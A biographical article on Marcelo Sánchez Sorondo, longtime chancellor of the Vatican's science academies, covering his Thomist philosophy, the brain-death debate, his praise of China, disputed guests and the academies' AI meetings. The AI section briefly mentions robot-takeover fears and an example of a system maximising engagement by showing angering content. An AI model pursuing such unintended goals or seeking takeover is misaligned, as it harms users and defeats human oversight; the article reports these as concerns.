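# Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, philosopher, bishop and chancellor of the Pontifical Academies

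## Who is Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, and how did a historian of philosophy come to run two Vatican academies?

Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo (born 8 September 1942 in Buenos Aires) is an Argentine Catholic bishop and historian of philosophy. From 1998 to 2022 he was chancellor of two learned societies in the Vatican, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences (PAS) and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences (PASS). His books are about Aristotle, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and the German philosopher Hegel. People interested in artificial intelligence tend to know of him because the academies held meetings on AI while he ran their office, and because he argued in writing that an AI can only be an instrument. Some of what he did and said as chancellor drew heavy criticism.

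### The two academies and their chancellor

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences (PAS) is the Vatican's academy of natural scientists. It grew out of the Accademia dei Lincei ("academy of lynxes"), which the young Roman prince Federico Cesi founded in 1603 and Galileo later joined. That society closed after Cesi's death. Pius IX revived it in 1847, and Pius XI gave it its present name and form in 1936. Sánchez Sorondo recounts this history in *Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2002), an article for INTERS, an encyclopaedia of religion and science. He quotes the academy's 1976 statutes, which give its goal as "the promotion of the progress of the mathematical, physical and natural sciences", together with the study of the epistemological questions those sciences raise (questions about what science can know, and how).

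The academy has eighty members, who serve for life. They elect new members, whom the pope then appoints. According to the INTERS article, they choose men and women "of every race and religion" for their science and their moral standing. In a 2001 *Science* article, summarised in the Vatican Observatory's *Science and Religion Advance Together at Pontifical Academy*, Charles Seife noted that the charter requires an "acknowledged moral personality" and that the pope looks for more than scientific eminence. Members need not be Catholic or even religious. Stephen Hawking, an atheist, was a member, and Werner Arber, a Swiss microbiologist and a Protestant, was president from December 2010 to June 2017, according to the list of officers in GCatholic's *Pontifical Academies of Sciences*. Around the Second World War, the academy also published work by Jewish Italian scientists whom the race laws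 of 1938 had pushed out of academic life, among them the mathematicians Tullio Levi-Civita and Vito Volterra.

Sánchez Sorondo goes further in the same article, writing that national, political and religious factors do not influence the academy's deliberations. He is describing his own institution as its chancellor, and his claim is harder to check than a membership list. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, pays the academy's expenses, and popes have often used its sessions to address the scientific world. The best-known case is John Paul II's 1979 speech calling for a new examination of the Galileo affair.

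John Paul II founded PASS, the much younger academy, in January 1994 for economics, sociology, law and related fields. Under article 1 of its statutes, which EWTN's *Pontifical Academy of Science* quotes, PASS promotes these disciplines "in the light of the social doctrine of the Church", the body of Catholic teaching on work, property, poverty and the state. The 1976 statutes of PAS include no such clause in their definition of its goal. So the same chancellor served one academy with a purely scientific purpose and another whose purpose includes a religious point of view. Both meet in the Casina Pio IV, a sixteenth-century villa in the Vatican gardens.

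The chancellor of PAS and a council help the president govern the academy. The pope picks the president, a scholar, from among the members. The chancellor needs no scientific distinction and is a member only because of his post, as are the director of the Vatican Observatory and the prefects of the Vatican's library and archive. The offices of chancellor and president are easy to confuse. The Spanish journal that published Sánchez Sorondo's *Antropología tomista* (2016) printed "president" of PAS under his name when Arber was president. Writing for the Vatican's own news service, Bordoni (2022) said in *Cardinal Turkson Chancellor for Pontifical Academies for Sciences and Social Sciences* that the pope had chosen Sánchez Sorondo's successor "to head" both academies.

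The nearest fuller description of a chancellor's duties is in the statutes of the Pontifical Academy for Life. Under these, the chancellor works with the president to direct and govern the academy's activities and may represent it in the president's name (Holy See Press Office, 2026). The statutes are only a rough guide to Sánchez Sorondo's role at PAS and PASS, since they belong to another academy and postdate his time in office, but they fit what is visible of his work. Between 2000 and 2007 he edited or co-edited more than a dozen volumes of the two academies' proceedings and papers, on subjects including food supply, globalisation, stem cells and brain death, and wrote introductions to many of them.

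Continuity and the academies' place in the Vatican's organisation both strengthened the chancellor's position. Sánchez Sorondo worked with three presidents of PAS (the physicist Nicola Cabibbo, then Arber, then the economist Joachim von Braun) and under three popes. John Paul II's *Inde a Pontificatus* put the pontifical academies under the oversight of the Pontifical Council for Culture, except where the special statutes of PAS and the future PASS provided otherwise. PAS was under the pope's direct protection, so a chancellor the pope trusted had fewer officials above him than most people in the Vatican who ran a similar number of meetings and publications.

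### From Buenos Aires to the Vatican gardens

Sánchez Sorondo became a priest on 7 December 1968. The Holy See's *Marcelo Sanchez Sorondo* gives his diocese as Buenos Aires. *Bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo*, on the privately run database Catholic-Hierarchy, gives it as Rome, which is less likely to be right. He then studied in Italy, taking a degree in philosophy at the University of Perugia in 1976 and a doctorate in theology at the Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas (the Angelicum), the Dominican university in Rome.

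Sources give different dates for his doctorate. The biography in World Policy Conference's *Marcelo Sanchez Sorondo* (2016) gives 1974, while the CV in European Forum Alpbach's *Marcelo Sanchez Sorondo* gives 1978. The later date seems more likely, because the publication list in Academia Europaea's *Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo* includes a fifty-page extract from the thesis, printed at Salamanca in 1978. But he may have defended the thesis in 1974 and received the degree in 1978, since pontifical universities expect candidates to publish at least part of the thesis before they confer the degree.

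Records show that Sánchez Sorondo taught at the Pontifical Lateran University, also in Rome, though accounts of his life often have him training there. The *Yearbook* (2007) of the Pontifical Academy of St Thomas Aquinas, a third Vatican academy, lists him as lecturer in the history of philosophy from 1976 to 1982, full professor from 1982 to 1998, and dean of the philosophy faculty from 1987 to 1996. In 1998 he moved to the Libera Università Maria SS. Assunta (LUMSA), a Catholic university in Rome, to teach.

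John Paul II appointed him chancellor of both academies on 5 October 1998 (the World Policy Conference biography says November). Sánchez Sorondo was a historian of medieval theology, an unusual background for running the office of an academy full of physicists and biologists, but philosophy and the history of science are among that academy's recognised fields, and its statutes include epistemology. He already belonged to the Pontifical Academy of St Thomas Aquinas, which he had joined in May 1989 and whose secretary he became in 1999. He also had relevant experience getting specialists to write on a common theme, having edited seven large collective volumes at the Lateran between 1990 and 1998, including one on physics and the philosophy of nature, one on time and history, and one on life. This background makes the appointment easier to understand, but it doesn't prove why the pope chose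 him.

John Paul II named Sánchez Sorondo titular bishop of Forum Novum (in Italian, Vescovio) on 23 February 2001 and consecrated him on 19 March. A titular bishop holds the title of a former diocese and has no territory to govern, so he could continue as chancellor. In 2009 Academia Europaea, a European association of scholars, elected him to its section for philosophy, theology and religious studies.

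His term ended in 2022, a few months before his eightieth birthday. On 4 April, Pope Francis named Cardinal Peter Turkson of Ghana, who had led the Vatican department for human development, as the next chancellor of both academies. Some lists end Sánchez Sorondo's term on that day, but Turkson didn't take up the post until 6 June, so Catholic-Hierarchy lists Sánchez Sorondo in office until 5 June.

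### Participation, Aristotle and Hegel

His first book, *La gracia como participación de la naturaleza divina según Santo Tomás de Aquino* (1979), is about grace, which in Christian theology is God's free gift of a share in his own life. The "participation" in the title is Aquinas's term for having in a limited way what another has fully. Aquinas's standard illustration is iron in a forge, which has fire without being fire and cools when someone takes it out. He thinks creatures have existence in this way. Nothing in what they are guarantees that they exist, whereas God simply is being. Grace is a second and higher participation, through which a human being may come to share in "the divine nature", a phrase from the Second Letter of Peter (1:4) that is central to the book.

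In his research summary for the yearbook of the Pontifical Academy of St Thomas Aquinas, Sánchez Sorondo states what he regards as the book's new result. He writes that a human being is free, and that a free being is *causa sui*. The Latin phrase can mean that a free person exists "for his own sake", unlike a slave, who exists for a master. This is the sense of the line in Aristotle from which the phrase descends. It can also mean "cause of himself", and Sánchez Sorondo takes this bolder reading. He holds that in the "order of re-creation", the remaking of a person by grace, each of us is a cause of our own growth and of the passing on of grace to another person, a "you" who freely wants it.

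In the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas argues that no creature can cause grace, because grace is a share in the divine nature and only God can give that nature. Creatures can at most serve as his instruments. Sánchez Sorondo does not address this objection in his short summary. The natural defence is that someone who participates in a power can really exercise it, though never as its source, much as hot iron can set wood alight. It is still fair to question whether such a dependent being should be called "his own cause".

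Sánchez Sorondo got his stress on participation from his teacher, Cornelio Fabro (1911–1995), an Italian priest and philosopher who taught at Perugia when Sánchez Sorondo took his degree there. Fabro had argued since the 1930s that participation was the centre of Aquinas's metaphysics, whereas many textbooks presented Aquinas as mainly a Christian editor of Aristotle. Sánchez Sorondo contributed an essay on participation and grace to a volume in Fabro's honour in 1984, and in the 1990s he wrote two more essays on Fabro's idea of freedom.

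He was writing on Aristotle at about the same time. A 1978 article deals with the "positivity of spirit" in Aristotle, and the short book *Aristotele e San Tommaso* followed in 1981. He argues that Aristotle was the first thinker to describe spirit positively, rather than by its lack of body, weight and location. Aristotle started from things people do, such as thinking, wanting and enjoying, and described them with two concepts he had first developed to explain movement. *Dynamis* is a power or capacity, and *energeia* is that power at work. A sleeping geometer has the power to prove a theorem, and exercises it when working through the proof. On Sánchez Sorondo's reading, the same two concepts later let Aristotle give an account of the living self that acts and suffers, a subject usually credited to modern philosophy.

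This is the link to Hegel, the subject of his longest book, *Aristóteles y Hegel* (1987). He had prepared for it by translating an essay of the same name by the German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann. Hegel's central concept is *Geist*, usually translated as spirit or mind, which comes to know itself through human thought, institutions and history. The title of a 1990 essay by Sánchez Sorondo states his thesis that Aristotle's noetic *energeia*, the activity of thought, is the speculative core of Hegel's *Geist*. The idea has good support in Hegel, who closed his *Encyclopaedia* with a long passage in Greek from Aristotle's *Metaphysics* about a divine thought that thinks itself.

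He still distinguishes between the two philosophers. Following Hegel, he holds that the essence of spirit is freedom, and that the ancient world, Aristotle included, was "light years away" from this idea. He concludes that historians should judge cultures and religions, including Christian history, by "realised freedom", the freedom people actually possess rather than freedom that remains only possible. This rule leaves open what counts as realised freedom, and he ties it to truth as John Paul II understood it. He applies this stringent standard to the Church's own past.

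### An argument from the tenses of verbs

Sánchez Sorondo wrote several pieces on *Fides et ratio*, John Paul II's 1998 encyclical on faith and reason. One of them, *Hacia una filosofía abierta a la fe*, identifies the encyclical's starting point as the dignity of the human person, who stands above all other beings through a capacity for the transcendent. In *Antropología tomista*, he makes the philosophical case for putting human beings in that position. He writes that philosophers should not fight a battle over natural facts that they have lost in advance, and that nobody may set an outside limit on the hypothesis that random variation and selection produced the human species. But he distinguishes two senses of "origin". Biologists trace a line of descent from things that already exist. Philosophers may also ask why anything that has being only by participation exists at all, and they start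 with a creature who already speaks and asks questions about itself.

That division of labour suits a man who had to work with scientists of every belief. But he still has to show that human beings have something philosophers can study and biologists cannot. To do this, he turns to a thirteenth-century dispute that he first wrote about in 1980. Aquinas opposed two views in Paris. In the arts faculty, Siger of Brabant and other followers of the Muslim philosopher Averroes held a view of the intellect that ruled out a personal mind, free will and immortality. Many theologians had adopted the Jewish philosopher Ibn Gabirol's doctrine that souls and even angels consist of form and matter. Sánchez Sorondo regards this second view as a kind of materialism, and he thinks the answer to it also works against modern materialists.

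The answer starts from a passage in the ninth book of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, and the steps are as follows.

1. Some doings are movements toward a result. While a man is building a house he has not yet built it, and once he has built it he is no longer building.
2. Other doings are complete at every moment. A woman who sees something has, at the same time, already seen it. Whoever lives well has lived well, and whoever is happy has been happy.
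3. The grammar marks a real difference. In acts of the second kind the present contains all that the past contributed, so they do not consist of a series of stages, one before and one after.
4. Succession of that sort, the before and after of physical change, comes from matter.
5. In such acts, then, human beings are in some way beyond the time of physical movement. In the spiritual ones, understanding and willing, they go beyond matter itself.

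The first three steps are strong, and philosophers of action still use the distinction. The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. Seeing passes the test as well as thinking does, yet Aristotle and Aquinas both held that seeing needs an eye. A lamp that is shining has also shone, so it passes too, although it is material. The test may therefore separate activities from processes without establishing what either is made of.

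A sentence Sánchez Sorondo quotes from Aquinas could give him a further premise, that the object of understanding is the true, the object of willing is the good, and both the true and the good extend as far as being itself. Sight, by contrast, is limited to what is visible. If thought is open to everything there is, a defender can argue that no organ could produce it, because every organ is built to respond only to some things. This argument is older and more serious than the one from tenses, and the case depends mostly on it. A materialist will reply that a physical system might represent things of any kind without being unlimited itself, just as a finite alphabet can spell words for anything.

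## What did he do as chancellor, and why was he criticised?

As chancellor, Sánchez Sorondo could influence the academies' topics, speakers, published proceedings and closing joint statements. He rarely did this alone, because academy members planned many of the meetings. The American biologist Paul Ehrlich, a guest at a 2017 workshop on extinction, wrote on the environmental blog MAHB that two academy members, Peter Raven and Partha Dasgupta, had arranged it. The National Catholic Register's *Population-Control Advocates' Vatican Appearance Draws Criticism* calls Sánchez Sorondo the workshop's chief organiser. Both can be true, since members could plan the science while the chancellor ran the event and answered for it in public.

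In his first years he focused mainly on globalisation and development. For PASS he edited *The Social Dimensions of Globalisation* (2000) and *Globalisation and Inequalities* (2002), and co-edited *The Governance of Globalisation* (2004). In 2000 he also edited volumes for PAS on the food needs of poor countries and on science for sustainable development. In 2004 he contributed essays on solidarity, charity and justice to two books on UN reform. His interest in poverty and the UN, which critics later linked to Pope Francis, therefore began at least nine years before Francis became pope.

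### When is a patient on a ventilator dead?

A ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has died. Many countries allow doctors to certify death at that point, and surgeons may then remove organs for transplant. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences held a meeting on this practice on 11 and 12 September 2006, and Sánchez Sorondo edited the proceedings, *The Signs of Death* (2007). He and twenty-seven others, most of them medical specialists, also signed a statement that the academy reissued as a booklet, *Why the Concept of Brain Death is Valid* (Battro, Bernat and colleagues, 2008). The academy added a notice that the opinions were the participants' and not its own.

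The signatories define brain death as the irreversible end of all vital activity in the brain, including the brain stem. It usually follows swelling, which raises the pressure inside the skull above that of the blood coming from the heart, so blood can no longer enter. They hold that brain death is death, and that doctors can diagnose it more reliably than death from a stopped heart. They cite a study by Flowers and Patel of 71 people who met the clinical criteria. Scans showed no blood flow to the brain in 70 of them, and a day later there was none in the other patient. They could also appeal to John Paul II, who said in 2000 that the criterion, rigorously applied, "does not seem to conflict with the essential elements of a sound anthropology".

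The main Catholic objection to the brain criterion concerns the unity of the body. The German philosopher Robert Spaemann holds in *Is Brain Death the Death of a Human Person?* (2011) that an organism is alive for exactly as long as it has internal unity. Alan Shewmon, an American neurologist who had once accepted the brain criterion, argued that a body can keep some of that unity without a working brain. If so, doctors who call such a patient dead must be assuming that the person is the brain or the mind, a philosophical claim that is hard to reconcile with the Catholic doctrine that the soul is the form of the whole body. Both also pointed to the embryo, which is a living unity before it has a brain.

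Sánchez Sorondo and twenty-four others signed a reply. In its medical part, they argue that someone whose spinal cord is severed high in the neck can live and work at home on a ventilator, while a brain-dead body on similar support usually fails within days. Some organs may last much longer, but surgeons can also keep a heart going outside the body, and nobody thinks that such a heart is an organism. They add that the embryo is a poor parallel because it has no organs yet for a brain to coordinate.

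The philosophical part comes from Aquinas, who distinguishes two ways in which the soul is united to the body. As the body's form, the soul directly makes it a living human body. As the body's mover, the soul acts through one part, which moves the others. Battro and colleagues identify that part as the brain. They argue that when the brain dies, the body can no longer work as a whole and is not fit to receive the soul, so the two separate. On this view, a person dies when the brain dies, even though the person is not identical to the brain.

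This answers the charge of confusing the person with the brain, but it deals less well with unusual cases, such as brain-dead women who have carried pregnancies to term. The signatories accept that this has happened, and compare the mother's body to a "technical vessel". A critic can reasonably ask why a body that can sustain a pregnancy is unfit for a soul, if the soul needs no intermediary to be the body's form. Aquinas is also an awkward authority here, since he followed Aristotle in treating the heart as the first mover. *Death by the Brain Criterion*, a later Catholic response to Shewmon, makes the more modest claim that an organ's function can be necessary for life even if that organ does not control all the others.

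The use of Aquinas is close to Sánchez Sorondo's own scholarship, so he may have drafted that part. But Cardinal Georges Cottier, a Dominican theologian and one of the signatories, could equally have written it.

### Slavery, climate and the United Nations

Pope Francis, elected in 2013, gave the academies a more public role. Valenzuela (2015), who interviewed Sánchez Sorondo for the Chilean newspaper *El Mercurio*, described PAS as one of the pope's supports in fighting "new forms of slavery" (human trafficking, forced labour and prostitution), which had an estimated total of up to 30 million victims, and in preparing scientific material for *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. A world meeting of mayors had recently discussed slavery, and Sánchez Sorondo invited judges to a meeting in Rome in June 2016. When an ally of Argentina's president criticised the pope over the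 judges' meeting, Sánchez Sorondo told Piqué (2016) that Francis was serving the common good and that every government should take an interest.

He saw the two campaigns as connected. In La Nación's *Sánchez Sorondo*, an interview with the Argentine daily, he called *Laudato si'* fundamentally a social encyclical. Environmental damage creates poverty, he argued, and this feeds forced labour, prostitution, the sale of organs and organised crime. The UN Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015, cover much of the same ground. Sánchez Sorondo sat on the Leadership Council of the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, according to his author page at Project Syndicate, and worked with the network's head, the American economist Jeffrey Sachs. A critic who had shared a platform with him in December 2015 complained, in the IEA's *Yes, China has liberalised a lot after Mao*,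 that he would "brook no opposition" to this collaboration. (The IEA is a British free-market think tank.)

The work on trafficking included the Summit on Organ Trafficking and Transplant Tourism, held on 7 and 8 February 2017 and attended by some eighty transplant doctors, health officials and lawyers. According to PBS NewsHour's *One doctor's war against global organ trafficking* (2017), two Chinese delegates and 75 other people signed its statement, which condemned the use of prisoners' organs and called for national laws against transplant crimes. The signatories came from more than forty countries. The statement, which the International Society of Nephrology also endorsed, called trafficking in people for their organs a crime against humanity.

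The academy held a climate conference in 2015 that Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, attended. Its workshop on extinction, held from 27 February to 1 March 2017, covered climate as one cause of the loss of species. In a joint text, the Holy See Press Office's *Final communiqué of the seminar "Biological extinction"* (2017), the participants put the current rate of extinction at about 1,000 times the historical rate and said that as many as half of all species might be gone by the end of the century. The richest 19% of people use well over half of the world's resources, and the participants called wealth redistribution "an inescapable condition" of sustainability. They estimated that ending extreme poverty would cost about $175 billion.

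### Praise for China

On 2 February 2018, the Spanish edition of the news site Vatican Insider published an interview with Sánchez Sorondo about a recent visit to China. "Right now," he said, "those who are best implementing the social doctrine of the Church are the Chinese."

AsiaNews' *Msgr. Sanchez Sorondo* (2018) gives his reasons. He thought the Chinese valued work, as St Paul had, and put the common good first, whereas liberals in the West had dismissed it as an empty idea. In his view, China was keeping to the Paris climate agreement, while oil companies had influence over President Trump. He saw China's adherence to the agreement as a defence of human dignity in the spirit of *Laudato si'*. He also said that China had no shantytowns and that its young people did not take drugs.

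Bernardo Cervellera, the priest who edited AsiaNews, replied in *Msgr. Sanchez Sorondo in Wonderland* that the Beijing authorities had spent months demolishing homes in the south of the city and driving out tens of thousands of migrant workers. He wrote that Chinese prisons were full of drug dealers and addicts, and that new rules, in force since the day before the interview appeared, had closed unofficial churches and left at least six million Catholics without a place to meet. Cervellera accepted that China had lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty and had stayed in the Paris agreement, but said it had so far only promised to act on pollution. He thought holding China up as a model made "a laughing stock of the Church".

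Others were harsher. In National Review's *A Vatican-Based Bishop Extols China* (2018), the American Catholic writer George Weigel cited China's labour camps, compulsory abortions and limits on where people may live, and urged the Vatican to retire Sánchez Sorondo. UCA News' *Chinese Catholics condemn Vatican official's comments* (2018) reports anger among Catholics in China. One priest from the underground church, which worships without state approval, said justice was no longer being upheld.

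Matthew Schmitz made a more philosophical criticism in *Is China a Model of the Common Good?*, published in First Things. He cited the Thomist Charles de Koninck, who warned in 1943 that totalitarian governments use the common good as a pretext for enslaving people. De Koninck argued that citizens share in a common good, so a state cannot serve it by forcing them to submit. This is a serious objection to a scholar of Aquinas, and Sánchez Sorondo's own rule that historians should judge cultures by the freedom people actually have also supports it. His reasons for praising China covered work, climate and social order but left out religious and political freedom.

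He did not back down, and in September 2018, while in Xi'an for a meeting on transplants, he told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that China respected human dignity and observed the common good, as AsiaNews (2018) reported. He also dismissed opponents of an agreement between China and the Vatican as a small minority. He was past 75, the normal retirement age for bishops, but Francis kept him in office until 2022.

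### Three disputed guests

His invitations had caused trouble before the China interview. In April 2016 Bernie Sanders, then seeking the Democratic nomination for US president, spoke at a PASS conference at the Vatican on Catholic social teaching. Some Catholics objected because Sanders supported abortion rights. Margaret Archer, the British sociologist who was president of PASS, accused him of "monumental discourtesy" for seeking an invitation without going through her, as Groden (2016) reported in *Fortune*. Sánchez Sorondo said in Malay Mail's *Papal official denies report Sanders invited himself to Vatican* (2016) that the invitation was his own idea. Christian Today's *Pope Francis did not invite Bernie Sanders to Vatican event* reported him as saying that Archer had agreed to it. The Tablet's *View from Rome* sided with Archer, saying she had been "kept out of the loop".

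The organ summit of February 2017 drew more serious criticism because the Chinese delegates included Huang Jiefu, a former deputy health minister who led his country's transplant reforms. Huang said China had stopped using executed prisoners' organs in January 2015. Jacob Lavee, president of Israel's transplantation society, told the summit that nobody could verify this, and told a reporter that Huang should not have been invited. Wendy Rogers, an Australian medical ethicist, said that giving Huang a platform lent credibility to his claims. Sánchez Sorondo denied that the Vatican was covering up for China, the National Catholic Reporter wrote. When asked whether illegal transplants continued there, he said "We can't say", but added that he wanted to strengthen the movement for change, according to AsiaNews' *As Vatican defends China over organ trafficking*.

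Ehrlich's invitation to the extinction workshop later that month drew the largest protest. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) had called for strong measures to limit population, and he supported abortion as one of them. Nearly 11,000 people signed a petition against his visit, Premier Christian News reported. Sánchez Sorondo told Catholic News Service (carried by CatholicPhilly, 2017) that he cared only about scientists' achievements and that "their private opinions are their opinions". He said that what mattered was the meeting's conclusions, and that it was "crazy" to imagine they would contradict Church teaching on human life.

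He was right on that point. The communiqué describes population growth but does not recommend population control. C-Fam had opposed the invitation, but even its *Vatican Academy of Science Says Population Control is Not "Crucial"* reported his view that consumption and the distribution of wealth mattered more. Ehrlich wrote that almost everyone at the workshop saw overpopulation as one cause of extinctions, and that they had "carefully avoided" contraception.

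Sánchez Sorondo defended such invitations by saying that the Church gained more from dialogue than from constant criticism. Ehrlich praised the academies for holding that "all voices should be heard". Glenn Juday, an ecologist critical of Ehrlich, told the National Catholic Register that the academy thought people were more likely to accept a Church statement if scientists with different views had agreed on the facts behind it. Francis Delmonico, the Harvard surgeon who planned the organ summit, saw Huang's presence as a chance to get China to condemn in writing the use of prisoners' organs. China did so, but Delmonico later admitted that he could not guarantee the practice had completely stopped.

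These arguments work best when critics attend too. Lavee could challenge Huang directly, and at the 2006 meeting on brain death the only philosophical paper was by Spaemann, who opposed the majority. But the academies kept reporters out of the extinction workshop and turned away at least two academics who had flown from the United States to observe it. The Register also reported that PAS had refused to invite additional specialists to balance Huang.

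The case for inviting Sanders was weaker because he had no scientific expertise to offset his views on abortion, and Sánchez Sorondo chose him largely for his politics. In a newspaper report archived by News Sniffer, Sánchez Sorondo called Sanders's concerns "very analogous" to the pope's.

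## How did the academies come to take up AI, and what did their meetings conclude?

The academies held three meetings on artificial intelligence while Sánchez Sorondo was chancellor, in 2016, 2018 and 2019. Their interest grew out of more than a decade of PAS work on neuroscience and on how children learn. Some of the researchers behind that work went on to ask how much of the brain's activity machines could copy.

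### From brains to machines

In November 2012 PAS held a three-day working group on neuroscience and the human person. Antonio Battro of Argentina's National Academy of Education edited the proceedings with two brain researchers, Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France in Paris and Wolf Singer of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt. In his paper for the meeting, Battro (2012, *Neurosciences and the human person*) described teaching as unique to humans and used a Socratic dialogue as his example.

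Eighteen participants, including Sánchez Sorondo, signed a closing statement, which a Spanish-language blog reprinted as the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Neurociencias y Persona humana* (2014). They expected new devices to soon link human brains to computers and robots, relieving paralysis but raising hard ethical questions. They also recorded a disagreement between the neuroscientists, who wanted to explain thought in material and computational terms, and the philosophers, who replied that some human activities may not depend on matter. One of the philosophers' examples was a sense of time without the succession found in physical movement. This example closely resembles Sánchez Sorondo's argument from Aristotle's verbs, so he may have supplied it, though Enrico Berti, a leading Aristotle scholar, also signed.

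If thought is a kind of computation, a computer might be able to think. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences (PAS) held a workshop on this question, "Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence", from 30 November to 1 December 2016. In the proceedings, published under the same title, Battro and Dehaene (2017) present the workshop as the successor to the academy's meetings on neuroplasticity and education (2011) and on neuroscience and the person (2012). They ask whether artificial systems can mimic every aspect of brain function. Half of the programme covered the state of AI, robotics and brain-computer interfaces. The other half covered the "putative prerogatives of the human brain", such as creativity, consciousness and ethics, and whether machines could have them too.

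Battro and Dehaene are therefore the most likely people to have proposed the workshop, and nothing suggests that the idea came from the chancellor. Werner Arber, the academy's president, told a reporter for Angelus News (2016) that AI was not his area, but that the academy had to follow all current developments in natural science. PAS had also held a working group on big data in November 2015, so some members were already interested in computing itself.

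### What twenty people signed in 2016

The speakers disagreed about what machines could become. Dehaene said he did not know whether AI had a limit, and he had no objection to a machine making ethical judgements like a person's, if engineers could work out how to build one. Dominique Lambert, a philosopher of science from Namur in Belgium, said in Rome Reports' *Vatican analyzes the difference between humans and robots amidst AI advancements* (2016) that machines cannot make moral decisions. John Donoghue, who develops implants that let paralysed people control devices with brain signals, was more concerned with combining humans and machines, and asked whether it would be acceptable for someone to be 20 percent human and 80 percent machine.

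Twenty people signed the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016), though the printed list includes the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke twice. Five of them had also signed in 2012: Battro, Dehaene, Singer, Sánchez Sorondo and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke. The new signatories included Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook. The 2012 signatories had discussed the soul at length, but the 2016 statement does not mention the soul or God, and Patricia Churchland, a philosopher known for her materialist account of the mind, could sign it.

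The signatories found "no evidence" that a runaway intelligence "with a will of its own" was imminent. They wrote that AI was still far from human and lacked an overall mathematical framework. LeCun told reporters that a robot takeover was a matter for philosophical discussion because nobody had technology that was nearly powerful enough. Hawking had warned publicly that AI might one day end the human race, but the statement covered only the near future, so signing it did not contradict his warning.

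They saw more immediate dangers in the economy and in war. They wrote that computerised devices were already costing millions of jobs and widening the gaps in income and knowledge. If companies controlled AI, its profits might not reach everyone fairly. Military use might start a costly arms race. They also worried about children, because nobody knew how intelligent assistants would affect a developing brain, and they feared that adults might lose the motivation to do things that AI did better.

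Their recommendations were mostly about oversight.

- Governments should recognise that a major industrial revolution is under way and take new measures to manage it.
- Civil boards from outside the companies should evaluate all technologies, including military ones, repeatedly and in public.
- Engineers should take special care over "value functions", the measures of success that an AI system is built to maximise, because these may have "unexpected biases or inhuman consequences".
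- Safety and ethical tests could become a condition of releasing AI software, as crash tests are for cars.

The point about value functions is the closest the signatories came to what AI researchers now call the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what people actually want. For example, a system built to maximise the time people spend on a website may learn to show them whatever makes them angry, although nobody asked for that.

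Crash tests are a useful but incomplete comparison. Engineers can test a car against a few standard collisions because most real collisions resemble them. The signatories wanted tests of social impact and racial prejudice, which depend on who uses a system and for what, and a general-purpose system will be used in situations its testers never imagined. This is a reason to have outside boards repeat the evaluations after release, as the signatories proposed.

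Two of the statement's signatories, Hassabis and LeCun, had an interest in the result. The group welcomed companies' in-house ethics boards and their support for non-profit bodies that set good practice. Hassabis had set up an ethics board at DeepMind, and LeCun had helped to found a forum with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. But both also endorsed the call for outside review and the warning about companies keeping the profits.

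Ten years later, the reassurance about capabilities has held up least well. The signatories listed language and program induction (working out a program from examples) among the research problems then, and people now use commercial AI systems to write prose and software. "Far from human" is no longer a safe general description of AI, and a finding that nothing was imminent in 2016 is not evidence about late 2026.

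The fear of an arms race has proved better founded. On 16 July 2026, Nobel laureates meeting at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes the AI and nuclear arms races as "ongoing". The Vatican hosted the meeting, but that does not make it a PAS or PASS event.

Inequality and work also remain concerns. A Catholic media scholar writing in Fortune (2026) called wealth inequality "staggering" and said that new technologies were changing the nature of work. That is a commentator's view and does not measure how many jobs AI has eliminated. The 2016 signatories gave no source for their figure of millions of jobs, and the academies backed away from it in their later book.

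### Democracy and the technology companies

The second meeting, in March 2018, focused more on power than on intelligence. The academies later called it "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy", but Taipei Times (2018) gives a longer title, "Artificial Intelligence, Monopoly, Privacy and Democracy", which better describes the discussion. PAS organised the meeting, with participants from more than ten countries. News reports do not name the person who proposed it.

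Some participants complained that Google and Facebook were growing more powerful with very little scrutiny, according to the Taiwanese Central News Agency's report *Technology helps advance Taiwan democracy, said minister without portfolio*. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's minister for digital policy, gave the more hopeful example of vTaiwan, an online platform run by Tang's office on which transport regulators had worked through a dispute with Uber drivers. The example partly answered the complaint by showing a government using technology to consult the public, but it did not show how a state could restrain a company the size of Google.

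Sánchez Sorondo praised Tang's speech and invited the minister to future meetings. Five weeks earlier, Vatican Insider had published an interview in which he praised China, which claims Taiwan as its own territory. His sympathy for Beijing did not stop him from welcoming a Taiwanese minister. Rumours were circulating that the Holy See might soon establish relations with Beijing, and Taiwan's ambassador said that Tang's visit had helped his country's ties with the Vatican. Tang did not criticise China in the speech.

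### The 2019 conference and its book

PAS and PASS held the third meeting together on 16 and 17 May 2019, under the title "Robotics, AI and Humanity: Science, Ethics and Policy". According to Gomes (2019), in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*, the organisers thought that experts had studied AI in medicine, farming, employment and war separately, and wanted a fuller picture of how these uses were connected. They also wanted to compare its effects on rich and poor countries, on cities and the countryside, and on the young and the old. Angela Kane, a disarmament specialist, called for regulation across many fields, including rules against lethal autonomous weapons, as VCDNP's *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2019) reports. (VCDNP is the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where she was a senior fellow.)

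The participants issued a concluding statement, and the editors used parts of it in the introduction to an open-access book, von Braun, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*. The book has four parts:

| Part | Chapters | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 4 | How AI differs from the brain; machine learning; consciousness |
| Society | 5 | Manufacturing, poverty, food, schools, finance |
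| Armed conflict | 3 | Battlefield robots, the ethics of their use, nuclear deterrence |
| Human relations with AI | 9 | Religion, friendship, rights, responsibility, regulation |

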